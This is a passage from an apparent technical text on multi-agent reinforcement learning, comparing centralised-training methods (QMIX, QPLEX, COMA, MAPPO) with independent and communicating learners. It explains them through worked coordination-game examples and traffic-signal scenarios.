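With random data, the monotonic fit matches the best outcome exactly but fits the others less accurately as a result. With data that favour B, it matches the 6 exactly and leaves an error on the 10, because the 10 occurs only 4% of the time. Pooling the data gives the algorithm the evidence it needs to choose A, but that evidence helps only if the method can represent how the two actions interact.

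### Representing the interaction

*Weighted QMIX* (2020) keeps monotonic mixing but gives some errors less weight. According to Amato, it trains a second network without the monotonic restriction and uses it to find joint actions that look better than the current choice. Errors on these actions and on the current choice get full weight in the fit, while errors on the rest are multiplied by a fraction α. With α = 0.1, the best monotonic fit in the A/B game again favours A even when each controller plays B 80% of the time, provided that the unrestricted network has learned the payoffs.

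QPLEX (2021) removes the restriction itself. It writes the joint value as

$$Q_{tot} = \sum_i \big[V_i + \lambda_i(s,\mathbf{a})\,A_i(a_i)\big]$$

where *V*ᵢ is the value of agent *i*'s best action and *A*ᵢ is the shortfall of the action it took. The shortfall is zero for the best action and negative for any other. The positive weight λᵢ can depend on everyone's actions, so the same mistake can cost more in one combination than in another. In the A/B game, let the two *V* terms add up to 10, and let each controller's shortfall be 0 for A and −1 for B. If only one controller plays B, a weight of 10 makes the total 0. If both play B, weights of 2 each make it 10 − 2 − 2 = 6. The values are now exact, and each controller can still find the best joint action by itself.

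Wang and colleagues proved that learning leads to the optimal values if a method can represent every function allowed by the matching condition and the data include every joint action. In their experiments with fixed datasets from nine StarCraft maps, VDN learned poorly, while QPLEX and QTRAN, an earlier method that is also not limited to sums, did much better. But methods that can represent more functions can be harder to train. In Rashid and colleagues' tests, where the agents gathered new data as they learned, QTRAN did not perform well on one fairly easy map and took far longer to learn than VDN and QMIX on another.

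The optimality proof also relies on the strong assumption that each agent can work out the full state from its own observation. Amato adds that the usual implementations of QPLEX compute its weights from the state rather than from the agents' joint history, so they lose some of its generality when agents see only part of the state.

### Central critics

A central critic doesn't have to be split into individual values, because the agents don't use it to choose actions. Each agent has a separate policy, or actor, and the critic only judges what the actors do. In the basic version, the critic estimates the team's return from the joint history and joint action, and each actor's parameters ψᵢ follow the gradient

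$$\nabla_{\psi_i} J = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})\,\nabla_{\psi_i}\log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\,\big]$$

This is REINFORCE with a learned value in place of the observed return. Engineers can delete the critic after training without changing how any agent acts. The critic estimates how well these separate policies do together, not what a central controller could achieve.

MADDPG (2017) applied this idea to continuous actions, such as a motor's torque, where a network can't list a value for every option. Each agent has a deterministic policy μᵢ that outputs one action, and the update in its cooperative form is

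$$\nabla_{\psi_i} J = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\nabla_{\psi_i}\mu_i(h_i)\;\nabla_{a_i} Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})\,\big|_{a_i=\mu_i(h_i)}\,\big]$$

The second factor is the slope of the critic, which measures how much the team's value would rise if this agent pushed slightly harder while the others kept their actions the same. The first factor converts that slope into a change in the policy's parameters. During training, the agents add random noise to their actions to explore, and the algorithm uses a replay buffer. MADDPG also handles agents with opposed rewards by giving each its own critic, which still takes in every agent's information. Deployment requires only the policies μᵢ.

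COMA, short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, uses its critic to assign credit. It asks how much better the chosen action was than the agent's usual behaviour, with the teammates' actions held fixed:

$$A_i(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) = Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid h_i)\,Q(\mathbf{h},a_i',a_{-i})$$

The counterfactual baseline averages the critic's estimates of the team's return over the agent's possible actions, weighting each action by its probability under the agent's policy. A good move by a teammate raises both the baseline and the estimate for the action taken, so much of its effect cancels when the baseline is subtracted. No simulator has to replay the scene, because the critic estimates the outcomes of the actions not taken. The additive fit contains a similar comparison, since it subtracts a share of the average outcome from the average for each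 action. The critic and the baseline are both discarded after training.

In the A/B game, suppose COMA has a perfect critic and each controller plays B 80% of the time. When both play A, controller 1's baseline is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2, so its advantage is 8. When it plays A and its partner plays B, the baseline is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 and the advantage is −4.8. Weighted by how often the partner plays each action, the average advantage of A is 0.2 × 8 − 0.8 × 4.8 = −2.24. The same calculation for B gives +0.56. The controllers therefore move further towards B, even though the critic correctly assigns a value of 10 to both playing A. The critic needs to represent the interaction, but that isn't sufficient if each policy's update averages over what its teammates currently do.

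MAPPO (2022), or multi-agent PPO, makes a single change to the independent PPO described earlier. It replaces each agent's local value estimate with one based on the joint history:

$$\hat{A} = r + \gamma \hat{V}(\mathbf{h}') - \hat{V}(\mathbf{h})$$

Each actor then maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_i \hat{A},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\big), \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_i^{\text{new}}(a_i \mid h_i)}{\pi_i^{\text{old}}(a_i \mid h_i)}$$

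The ratio ρᵢ measures how much more or less likely the action is under the new policy than under the old one. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a traffic signal's old policy extended the green light 20% of the time. If extending it turned out well, raising that probability above 24% does not further improve the objective for this batch of data. With several agents, the limit also reduces non-stationarity. As in the other methods with critics, only the actors are deployed.

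*ACPO* shows the weakness of this whole family on a harsher version of the A/B game, in which two agents each choose from three actions. They receive a reward of 5 if both choose A, 10 if both choose B, 20 if both choose C, and −20 if their choices differ. Both agents start by playing A 60% of the time. Idealised versions of the schemes behind MAPPO and HAPPO (a related method that updates one agent after another) both settled on A. They reach C only if the agents strongly favour it from the start.

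### Hidden information can mislead a critic

Amato calls it incorrect to give the critic only the true state when the agents see only part of it, although the simulator has the true state and MADDPG and COMA made this approach popular. In a standard example, a tiger is behind one of two doors, and the agents can listen for it before they open one. The more often they hear it on the left, the safer the right-hand door becomes. A critic that takes in only the state has one value for "tiger on the left" and another for "tiger on the right", however often the agents have listened. Listening therefore never appears to help, and the agents learn to open a door without listening first.

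Giving the critic both the state and the joint history solves this problem. The state then adds to what the agents know instead of replacing it, and averaging over the possible states gives the correct value for each history. These critics often perform best in experiments, although comparisons between central and local critics in general have produced mixed results. Value factorisation avoids the problem because the state only affects how the individual values combine, and each agent still chooses actions using values based on its own history.

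### What researchers use now

All the algorithms described so far except *ACPO* date from before 2025, and several are now important mainly for their ideas. In the September 2026 revision of his text, Amato reports that MADDPG and COMA are no longer widely used and that VDN often serves as a baseline. He calls QPLEX one of the best-performing CTDE methods and some form of MAPPO the most widely used method with a central critic. *L2M-AID* (2025), a system for defending industrial equipment against cyberattacks, is a typical application. It trains its agents using MAPPO with a critic that receives the global state, then discards the critic so that the deployed agents can respond quickly without a central controller.

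Researchers have also begun to train teams of language models together. *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization* (2025) argues that CTDE suits such teams. During training, a central critic receives the full transcript, the tool logs and the unfinished work, so it can detect problems that no single agent would notice, such as a reviewer repeating another's checks or a programmer starting before the requirements are settled. After training, each agent receives only its part of the work, a short summary of what the other roles have done and some recent history. This keeps prompts short and restricts each agent to the information it is allowed to read.

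Other work trains language models without a critic. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, as fast becoming the standard for training agents. The model attempts the same task *N* times, and the algorithm scores each attempt against the rest of the group:

$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_N)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_N)}$$

*DecArena* (2026), a benchmark for large decentralised teams, applies this to whole team runs. The current policy plays each training task eight times, with the agents acting separately, and the update makes every action in an above-average run more likely. If two of the eight runs get a reward of 1 and the others get 0, the successful runs score about 1.7 and the failures about −0.6. *DecArena* calls this online interaction, but it takes place in training environments. The method requires repeated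 runs of the same task, and a live system can't repeat the same situation eight times.

GRPO also brings back the problem of credit assignment, because every agent in a run receives the same score. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, describes several responses. The most cautious is to train only the orchestrator, the agent that coordinates the others, so that only one policy needs credit. Another is to train all the agents against a shared baseline, which is unstable in its simplest form and requires normalising each agent's scores separately. The most flexible and laborious is to give different agents or roles their own learning signals, in some cases from a central critic. VDN, COMA and MAPPO reflect the same choices for smaller networks, but none of these options has yet become standard for teams of language models.

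### Acting without seeing each other

One objection to joint training is that it ends just when coordination starts to matter. Deployed agents still can't see what the others observe or do, so it is unclear what they gain from having learned together.

Agents can often coordinate without communicating during execution if they have agreed on a convention in advance, just as two people who have agreed to meet under the station clock don't need to phone each other on the way. Joint training can supply that convention when two controllers must match their choices and both ways of matching are equally good.

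*ACPO* takes this further by having agents predict one another. If agent 2 has a copy of agent 1's policy and sees the same state, it can calculate the probability of each of agent 1's possible actions without receiving a message. *ACPO* treats a simultaneous decision as if the agents made it in sequence, each accounting for the action probabilities of those before it. Each agent's critic learns from the next agent's critic, and the last agent's critic learns from the reward and the following step.

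In the A/B game, agent 1 can now consider what would happen if it always played A. Agent 2 would know this and also play A, so the plan is worth 10. Always playing B is worth 6, so agent 1 chooses A no matter how often the two played B before. *ACPO* proves that its method reaches the team optimum when the agents see the full state and can store their values in tables. The method's neural-network versions outperformed strong competing methods on warehouse robots, StarCraft battles and simulated robot bodies, by a margin that grew with the number of agents.

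The objection is much stronger when each agent has private information. In the earlier example of two rescuers and two doors, joint training cannot make separate policies as good as a planner who sees both signals, because neither rescuer knows when the signals disagree. There are also no individual values that satisfy the matching condition for all four combinations of signals, whether the method uses a sum, monotonic mixing or QPLEX. When both signals point to the same door, the best joint action is for both rescuers to go there, so each rescuer's best individual action must be to follow its own signal. But when the signals differ, this sends them to different doors, which is the worst joint action.

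Prediction also becomes less reliable here. Agent 2 can't calculate agent 1's action probabilities exactly if they depend on observations that agent 2 never received, so *ACPO* has to approximate them. The agents also learn to make these predictions during training, so if a contractor installs new software in one traffic signal, its neighbours will continue to predict the old software's actions until someone retrains them.

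## The case for learning alone in the running system

Suppose three companies maintain the signals along one road, and none will share its software or data with the others. The companies can't train the signals together, either at the start or after an update. Amato points out that without a central training phase, agents have to learn separately while they interact with the real environment, even if pooling might have helped them. The case for online decentralised learning therefore depends on how often such situations arise, and doesn't require separate learners to find better policies. Jiang and colleagues want more research on decentralised methods, but accept that CTDE performs better when the task is fixed and the setting allows central components.

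### Why there may be no central phase

A simulator of a shared system has to include the other agents. Engineers can measure how quickly a queue clears and program that in, but how a rival company's driverless cars merge depends on software that the rival keeps secret and can update at any time. Jiang and colleagues give such cars as their example of agents that can't share information about their actions. When companies refuse to share data, they can also leave everyone without an accurate simulator.

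Central methods also have difficulty when agents join or leave, or when agents with unknown policies appear, as happens on public roads and in online games. For example, a central critic built for twelve traffic signals has no input for a thirteenth installed later.

Agents may also have different goals. Yongacoglu and colleagues mention a model of a local electricity market in which participants sometimes sell power and sometimes buy it, and each sees only its own budget. A household has little reason to reveal its budget to a trainer that also trains its competitors. Even agents with the same goal may use different algorithms, for instance because they started with different beliefs about the system.

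Most research on mean-field games avoids these complications by using a simulator to generate data as if everyone followed the same policy, and then computing an equilibrium for one representative agent. Yongacoglu and colleagues, who call their aim "less computational and more descriptive", want to understand what behaviour emerges when agents with reasonable but limited learning rules share an environment. Because these agents learn from different local histories, their policies can differ radically even if their goals are identical, and a method that gives everyone the same policy can't find such outcomes. This aim would make sense even if central training always produced better policies, because rival firms would still learn separately.

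### Thousands of drivers

As an example of this approach, Yongacoglu and colleagues cite a study of ride dispatch in which each driver learns which orders to accept. A trip to a distant suburb pays well but leaves the driver where there are few new passengers. Li, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Ridesharing Order Dispatching with Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave each driver a reward based on its own fare, adjusted for the gap between demand and supply at the destination. They didn't use the total income of all drivers, because one driver's contribution would be too small to notice among thousands of others. In the independent version, the critic's only inputs were the driver's location, the time and the order's features.

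The study is a less direct example of online decentralised learning than this description suggests, because Li and colleagues trained their drivers in simulators, had them all share one Q-network and one policy network, and classed their methods as CTDE. One simulator used three weeks of data from the ride-hailing company DiDi and had about 7,000 drivers on average. In that simulator, the independent version earned 6.27% more than random dispatch, while a rule that served the most expensive orders first earned 4.78% more than random. A version whose critic also received the ratio of arriving drivers to available orders in the neighbourhood earned 7.78% more than random.

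These results show that values based on local inputs can work for thousands of agents. They also weaken the argument that large populations force agents to learn alone, since a single pooled number was enough to improve the result and still made sense when drivers went offline. Secrecy and the lack of a simulator are harder to overcome than population size.

### Independent Q-learning

The simplest way to learn alone is independent Q-learning, which gives each agent its own Q-table and the single-agent update. Agent *i* moves its old estimate part of the way towards a target *y*ᵢ:

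$$Q_i(h_i,a_i) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(h_i,a_i) + \alpha\,y_i, \qquad y_i = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q_i(h_i',b)$$

where *b* is any action that the agent could take next. The other agents don't appear in the formula, but their actions helped to produce both the reward *r* and the new history *h*ᵢ′. Amato shows that the entry therefore estimates an average over whatever the others happened to do. In a game with one state and one step, this average is

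$$Q_i(a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \hat{P}(a_{-i} \mid a_i)\; r(a_i,a_{-i})$$

where *P̂* is how often the others took the actions *a*₋ᵢ when agent *i* took *a*ᵢ.

In the A/B game, if controller 2 plays B with probability *p*, controller 1 values A at 10(1 − *p*) and B at 6*p*. The two values are equal when *p* is 0.625. When *p* is 0.8, A is valued at 2 and B at 4.8, so controller 1 settles on B.

Controller 1 has learned correctly, since B is the better reply to this partner. But the partner, controller 2, may have been playing B only because of a few unlucky early experiments. Controller 2 learns in the same way, so as controller 1 plays B more often, A becomes less valuable to controller 2 as well. Soon both play B except when they explore, and neither has any reason to change.

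In a closely related problem, called relative overgeneralisation, an action that does tolerably well with many partner actions looks better than one that belongs to the best joint action. *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games* (Wei and Luke, 2016) presents a lenient algorithm designed to overcome this problem.

Independent Q-learning has no general guarantee of convergence, but it often works well in practice, as Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017) note in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

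### Ignoring bad results

When controller 1 values A at 2, it is counting its partner's failures to match as evidence against A. Distributed Q-learning, which Martin Lauer and Martin Riedmiller introduced in 2000, instead assumes that the partner will eventually learn to cooperate. It keeps the best result so far:

$$Q_i(h_i,a_i) \leftarrow \max\{Q_i(h_i,a_i),\; y_i\}$$

If the values start at zero, one success on each matching pair sets A to 10 and B to 6. Later mismatches don't change these values, so both controllers choose A regardless of how often their partners have played B. When agents see the full state and the environment has no randomness, each agent learns the same value for each of its actions as a central Q-learner would learn for that action combined with the teammates' best actions.

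If the controllers earned 10 whether they both chose A or both chose B, they would still need a shared way to break the tie. Lauer and Riedmiller's agents do this by also storing an action, which they replace only when a new result beats the best value so far. Both controllers receive the same reward, so each stores its part of the first successful pair and keeps it.

Distributed Q-learning overvalues actions that earn a high reward by luck. Suppose the controllers now earn 12 or 0 with equal chance when both play B, an average of 6. After the first 12, both value B at 12 and choose it over A, which reliably earns 10 when both play it. Without seeing its partner's action, a controller can't tell whether the partner or chance caused a bad result. The values also never fall, which is a serious drawback in a live system. If roadworks cut the reward for both playing A from 10 to 3, the controllers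 would still value A at 10.

Hysteretic Q-learning (2007) counts bad results, but gives them less weight. If δ is the target *y*ᵢ minus the old estimate, the rule is

$$Q_i(h_i,a_i) \leftarrow Q_i(h_i,a_i) + \begin{cases}\alpha\,\delta & \text{if } \delta > 0\\ \beta\,\delta & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad \text{with } \beta < \alpha$$

The value of an action settles where the upward and downward corrections balance. If the partner plays B 80% of the time and β is a tenth of α, the value *Q* of A satisfies

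$$0.2\,(10 - Q) = 0.8 \times 0.1 \times Q$$

which gives about 7.1. The same calculation gives about 5.9 for B, so controller 1 chooses A and can start to draw its partner towards the better pair.

This raises the point at which the controller switches to B from 62.5% to about 87%. Two controllers that already prefer B and explore on 10% of steps will each play B 95% of the time, so they still value B more highly under hysteretic learning. To switch away from B, they would need a β less than about a twenty-eighth of α. But a smaller β makes them slower to adjust when conditions get worse, and more likely to overvalue an action that did well by luck.

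The second half of the table shows that risk in the game where the partner chooses at random and the reward is 12 or 0 when both play B. Ordinary independent Q-learning gets this game right, while hysteretic learning narrowly gets it wrong.

| | A, partner plays B 80% | B, partner plays B 80% | Choice | A, B pays 12 or 0 | B, B pays 12 or 0 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent** | 2 | 4.8 | B | 5 | 3 | A |
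| **Distributed** | 10 | 6 | A | 10 | 12 | B |
| **Hysteretic, β = α/10** | 7.1 | 5.9 | A | 9.1 | 9.2 | B |

### Optimism that wears off

A natural compromise is to be optimistic early, when partners are still experimenting, and realistic later. Lenient Q-learning gives each combination of history and action a temperature *T*, which starts high and falls as the agent gains experience with that action. The agent always learns from good results, but it learns from a bad one only with probability

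$$e^{-K\,T(h_i,a_i)}, \qquad T(h_i,a_i) \leftarrow \lambda\,T(h_i,a_i)$$

where *K* sets the strength of the leniency and λ, which is slightly below 1, sets how quickly it fades. With *K* = 2, a starting temperature of 1 and λ = 0.99, the agent counts about 14% of bad results at first, 48% after a hundred reductions in temperature and 91% after three hundred.

On average, ignoring some bad results has the same effect as giving all of them a lower learning rate, so lenient learning behaves like hysteretic learning with a β that rises towards α. In the original A/B game, against a partner that still plays B 80% of the time, A looks better only while the agent counts fewer than about 19% of bad results. Both controllers therefore have to settle on A before leniency fades. If they do, the later, more realistic phase does no harm, because A is the better choice once the partner plays it. The later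 phase also corrects the value of an action that was overvalued through luck, provided the agents still try it often enough.

Wei and Luke compared their lenient algorithm with others from the literature, and it placed in the top rank more often than any other technique. In *Hybrid Q-learning*, from *Hybrid Independent Learning in Cooperative Markov Games*, agents switch suddenly rather than gradually to learning average rewards, after a fixed period. This is awkward when agents join the system at different times, since a newcomer would still be optimistic when its neighbours were not. Leniency has a milder version of this problem because each temperature depends on the agent's own experience. Leniency also requires storing a temperature for every history and action, and the number of histories grows exponentially with their length.

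### Learning a policy alone

REINFORCE has to wait until the end of an episode to calculate returns, which makes it unsuitable for a road that never closes. Independent actor-critic methods can learn after every step. Each agent has its own policy and a local critic *V̂*ᵢ. After each step, it calculates δᵢ, the difference between the result and the critic's prediction, using the formula given earlier for independent PPO. It then changes the parameters of both:

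$$\psi_i \leftarrow \psi_i + \alpha\,\delta_i\,\nabla\log\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i), \qquad \theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \beta\,\delta_i\,\nabla\hat{V}_i(h_i)$$

Here θᵢ stands for the critic's parameters, and α and β are simply the learning rates of the policy and the critic.

These agents still average over what their partners do. If both controllers in the A/B game play B 80% of the time, an accurate local critic predicts 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 4.8 = 4.24. The average advantage is then 2 − 4.24 = −2.24 for A and 4.8 − 4.24 = 0.56 for B. COMA produced the same averages with a perfect central critic. Although the central critic accounts for the payoff of 10 when both play A, on average it moves the policies in the same direction as the local critic.

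Independent PPO uses the same δᵢ but limits how much each batch of experience can change the policy. Each agent needs to store only its own recent data. *EU-ETS under attack* (2026), a study of the European carbon market and the power sector, notes that adding agents doesn't enlarge each agent's networks, so total memory grows only in proportion to the number of agents. It also warns that independent PPO isn't guaranteed to avoid credit-assignment problems.

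*Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley, 2021) examines credit assignment in a version of the video game Space Invaders. Independent learners did no worse when two players received their combined reward than when each received its own. This is encouraging, but the test is mild because each player in a team of two is responsible for much of the shared reward. In another game, each of two agents had to reach a landmark that only the other knew. Independent deep Q-learners did much better when their networks could remember earlier observations, and with this memory they matched the centrally trained methods.

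But the agents in both games shared parameters, so these learners pooled their experience. Lee and colleagues tested independent learners that didn't share parameters in a predator-prey chase, and found that they did well individually but failed to learn to cooperate with their allies. The chase also differed from the other games in mixing cooperation with competition, so the lack of sharing may not explain the failure.

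### Old data about partners who have changed

For a single agent in a stable environment, a month-old record in the replay buffer is as useful as one from today. When other agents are also learning, the older record may reflect behaviour they have since changed.

Suppose controller 2 used to play B 80% of the time but now plays A 95% of the time. A is now worth 9.5 to controller 1, and B only 0.3. If nine-tenths of controller 1's buffer dates from before the change, and controller 1 tried both actions equally often throughout, its average for A is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 9.5 = 2.75. Its average for B is 0.9 × 4.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 4.35. It therefore keeps playing B until recent experience makes up more than about 23% of the buffer. By then, controller 2 may have stopped playing A because the two controllers' actions have rarely matched.

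Turning off the replay buffer, as some early researchers did, causes other problems. Foerster and colleagues found that ordinary replay beat no replay in every case they tested in StarCraft battles of three against three and five against five. Without a buffer, the networks overfitted to the agents' current behaviour once exploration declined, and their value estimates for other situations became stale. The buffer's outdated records made learning less efficient, but their variety still helped.

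They then tried two ways of handling the outdated records. One multiplies the error on each stored step by

$$\frac{\pi_{-i}^{\text{now}}(a_{-i} \mid s)}{\pi_{-i}^{\text{then}}(a_{-i} \mid s)}$$

so that a record counts for less if the other agents would now be unlikely to act that way. In the example, an old step on which controller 2 played B would have a weight of 0.05/0.8, or about 0.06. This produced only small improvements. It also requires each agent to know the probabilities behind the others' actions, which private learners on a live system don't have.

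The other method adds the training iteration and the current exploration rate to each observation as a "fingerprint". The network can then learn that an action was worth 2 early in training and 9.5 later. Fingerprints greatly improved the performance of networks without memory. Networks with memory benefited less, because they could often infer from the agents' random-looking moves that a record came from early in training.

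An agent can add its own iteration number without communicating, but the number is informative only if all the agents began learning at about the same time and explore on the same schedule. A traffic signal installed last week can't use its own iteration number to infer anything about a neighbour that has been learning for two years.

Researchers have also combined replay with the optimistic methods. Deep hysteretic learning uses its two learning rates with the shared random seeds described earlier. Deep lenient learning stores the amount of leniency with each record and groups similar states so that they share a temperature. In a simulated transport task with random rewards, *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* found that lenient agents were more likely than hysteretic ones to reach the optimal policy.

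### Newer methods for separate learners

The methods in Jiang and colleagues' survey make more careful assumptions about the other agents. I2Q has each agent assume that its teammates will respond to its action in the best possible way. In an environment without randomness, it does this by learning the value of moving from one state to the next:

$$Q_i(s,s') \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{s''} Q_i(s',s'')$$

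The agent then judges an action by the best next state it can lead to. If a heavy warehouse shelf moves only when two robots push it, a robot using this method values pushing as if the other will help. Like distributed Q-learning, this method goes wrong if the shelf sometimes moves by chance.

Best possible Q-learning, or BQL, separates chance from the partner's behaviour. For each possible set of partner policies, it averages the results, and it then keeps the highest average. In the game where both playing B earns 12 or 0, the best average for B is 6, which occurs when the partner always plays B. The best average for A is 10, so the controllers correctly choose A. In principle, the agent needs separate data for each way its partners might behave. The neural-network version uses a single buffer and relies on the partners' changing policies to supply the variety, so it benefits from the mixed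 data that harms ordinary replay.

DPO, or decentralised policy optimisation, takes the more cautious approach of limiting how much each agent changes. An agent estimates the benefit of a new policy from data in which its teammates used their old policies, and this estimate becomes less reliable as everyone changes. DPO therefore has each of *N* agents maximise

$$\frac{1}{N} L_i(\pi_i) - \beta_1\sqrt{D(\pi_i^{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi_i)} - \beta_2\, D(\pi_i^{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi_i)$$

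where *L*ᵢ is the estimated benefit and *D* measures how far the new policy is from the old one. With large enough penalties, these separate terms add up to a lower bound on the team's improvement, so agents that each raise their own term also improve the team's result. TVPO is a related method with a different measure of distance. Neither method promises the team optimum. If two controllers each start by playing B 80% of the time, their average reward is 4.24, and steady improvement can take them to 6 by making both always play B.

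I2Q, BQL, DPO and TVPO count as decentralised training because of the data each agent uses, but the published tests of all four used simulated games or simulated robots. Nobody has yet shown how they perform in a real system, where a bad policy early in learning could, for example, cause a traffic jam.

Another approach is to prepare agents for unfamiliar partners. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) trains sequence models, which take in the history of an interaction, against a varied population of other agents. It hypothesises that the models learn to recognise and respond to a partner within a single episode, without changing their networks. Such agents could adapt to a neighbour's new software faster than agents that use a Q-table. But adapting this quickly also lets slower-learning agents extort them, and training them requires a varied population.

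*Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Counterfactual Semantic-Social World Models* compares several separate learners on three simulated tasks (pursuit, coverage and deception), with 30 runs of each. On a normalised scale, independent Q-learning averaged 82.9, independent PPO 83.0 and DPO 85.1. Giving the two older algorithms a transformer network to process their observations raised both to about 84.4, which cut DPO's lead to less than a point.

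The paper's own method, CASTLE, averaged 95.7. It adds two predictive models to independent PPO, one of which forecasts the consequences of each available action, including how other agents may respond. After pretraining, each agent learns using only its own data. But to train the forecasting model, the researchers returned the simulator to stored states and ran each of the five actions four times from every state. Some of the stored behaviour came from agents trained with MAPPO. When pretraining left out the target task and used only the other two, the average fell to 87.4. Most of CASTLE's advantage over DPO therefore depended on pretraining on the target task in a simulator, which the three companies with signals on the same road can't do.

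## The case for learning alone but exchanging messages

Agents without a central trainer can still learn from each other. For example, each traffic signal on a road could learn from its own data while the road is open and also send its neighbours information that helps them learn. Researchers have tried sending a critic's parameters, a few selected experiences, whole policies, and estimates of what the rest of the population is doing. These messages differ in how much they reveal and in how similar the agents must be to use them.

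### Averaging critics

A traffic signal that measures only its own queue can't tell whether its timing plan helps the road as a whole. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents*, addressed this problem for agents that want to maximise the average of their separate rewards. Each agent keeps its own copy of a critic for the whole group, with parameters ωᵢ. After every step it corrects its copy using its own reward, sends the result to its neighbours, and takes a weighted average of its copy and theirs:

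$$\tilde{\omega}_i = \omega_i + \beta\,\delta_i\,\nabla Q(s,\mathbf{a};\omega_i), \qquad \omega_i \leftarrow \sum_j c_{ij}\,\tilde{\omega}_j$$

$$\delta_i = r_i - \mu_i + Q(s',\mathbf{a}';\omega_i) - Q(s,\mathbf{a};\omega_i)$$

The weights *c*ᵢⱼ sum to 1 for each agent, and μᵢ is the agent's running average of its own rewards, which replaces a discount factor. Each agent then improves its policy using the same counterfactual comparison as COMA, with values from its own copy of the critic.

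Suppose the two controllers in the A/B game now have separate rewards. When both play A, controller 1 receives 4 and controller 2 receives 16. When both play B, each receives 6. The averages are still 10 and 6, but controller 1 would prefer B if it counted only its own reward. For simplicity, we leave out μ and future rewards, start both estimates at zero and set β to 0.1. After both play A once, the estimates are 0.4 and 1.6, and averaging makes both 1. As they keep playing A, both estimates rise towards 10, so controller 1 learns that A is better for the pair.

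Zhang and colleagues note that the agents never send their rewards or policies, but this gives only limited privacy because an agent can sometimes work out a neighbour's reward from the messages it receives. In the example, controller 1 knows that its partner started at zero, so when it receives the number 1.6, it can work out that the partner's reward was 16. In a larger network, an agent may not know what its neighbour's parameters were before the update, which makes the calculation harder, but the method does not prevent it.

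For linear critics, Zhang and colleagues proved that all copies of the critic converge to the same estimate and that the policies settle close to a local optimum if the critic is accurate enough. These results hold even if communication links fail and return, as long as information can still spread through the whole network. But every agent must see the full state and everyone's actions, so the agents are joint-action learners that lack only each other's rewards. Many authors still call the method decentralised, and *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it under that heading.

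Bolliger, Zauter and Ziegler (2025), in *Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents*, removed the need to see the full state, but not the need to see the actions. They tested teams of two to ten agents that had to spread out over a set of landmarks. Averaging critics brought no improvement over the same learners without messages, and it became unstable with ten agents. A gentler method, which only penalises differences between neighbours' critics, remained stable but brought no improvement either. All the agents received the same reward, so there were no private rewards to share through messages, which may explain why the messages didn't help.

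### Sending a few surprising experiences

In *Selectively Sharing Experiences Improves Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gerstgrasser, Danino and Keren, 2024), each agent runs deep Q-learning on its own but shares some of its experiences. It compares the error in its latest prediction with the errors of its last 1,500 experiences. If the new error is among the largest, the agent sends that experience to all the others, which add it to their replay buffers as if it were their own.

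In one test, eight pursuers chased 30 randomly moving evaders, and at least two pursuers had to surround each evader. After 800,000 steps, independent learners earned a total reward of 181.4, while learners that aimed to share 10% of their experiences earned 454.5. Sharing between 1% and 10% worked best, and sharing everything did slightly worse than sharing nothing.

With eight agents, sharing 10% of experiences means that about 41% of those entering each buffer come from other agents. Sharing everything raises this to 88%, so an agent learns mostly from situations it didn't encounter. The choice of experiences also matters, because sharing a small random selection gave no significant improvement. The agents had to share experiences that they had predicted badly.

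The method also beat parameter sharing in this chase, roughly matched it in a team battle and did worse in a third game. Gerstgrasser and colleagues included parameter sharing as a best case for central training and didn't expect to beat it.

This works only if the agents are interchangeable, meaning that they have the same possible observations and actions and the environment responds to each in the same way. The sender also has to use its own errors to guess what will be useful to others. Each message contains a raw observation, an action and a reward, which companies that guard their data would refuse to send.

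### Mean-field games on a single run

If agents are interchangeable, they can also exchange whole policies. Mean-field games describe large populations of this kind. Every agent has the same possible states and actions, and its reward and next state depend on its own state, its own action and the mean field μ. The theory assumes infinitely many agents, so that no single agent can affect μ. An equilibrium is then a policy π\* and a mean field μ\* that fit together:

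$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi} V(\pi,\mu^*), \qquad \mu^* = I(\pi^*)$$

where *V* is an agent's expected return and *I*(π) is the mean field that results when everyone follows π. The policy is the best reply to the crowd, and the crowd consists of agents following that policy. Under certain smoothness conditions, the same policy is almost an equilibrium for a finite population of *N* agents, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*. Four times as many agents halve the error.

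Benjamin and Abate have a finite population learn such a policy during one continuing run. Nobody resets the agents, and the mean field is whatever their current policies produce. If a bad update scatters them across the map, they start the next round scattered. In their main experiments, each round went as follows:

1. Each agent acts for 500 steps and stores what happens.
2. It replays these records 100 times to estimate the Q-values of its current policy.
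3. It moves its policy towards actions with higher Q-values, but not too far from the old policy.
4. It follows the new policy for 100 steps and adds up the discounted rewards to get a score σ.
5. It broadcasts its policy and score to every agent within range, and then adopts one of the policies it now has, which may be its own.

The probability that agent *i* adopts the policy of agent *j* is

$$\Pr(i \text{ adopts } \pi_j) = \frac{e^{\sigma_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\sigma_k/\tau}}$$

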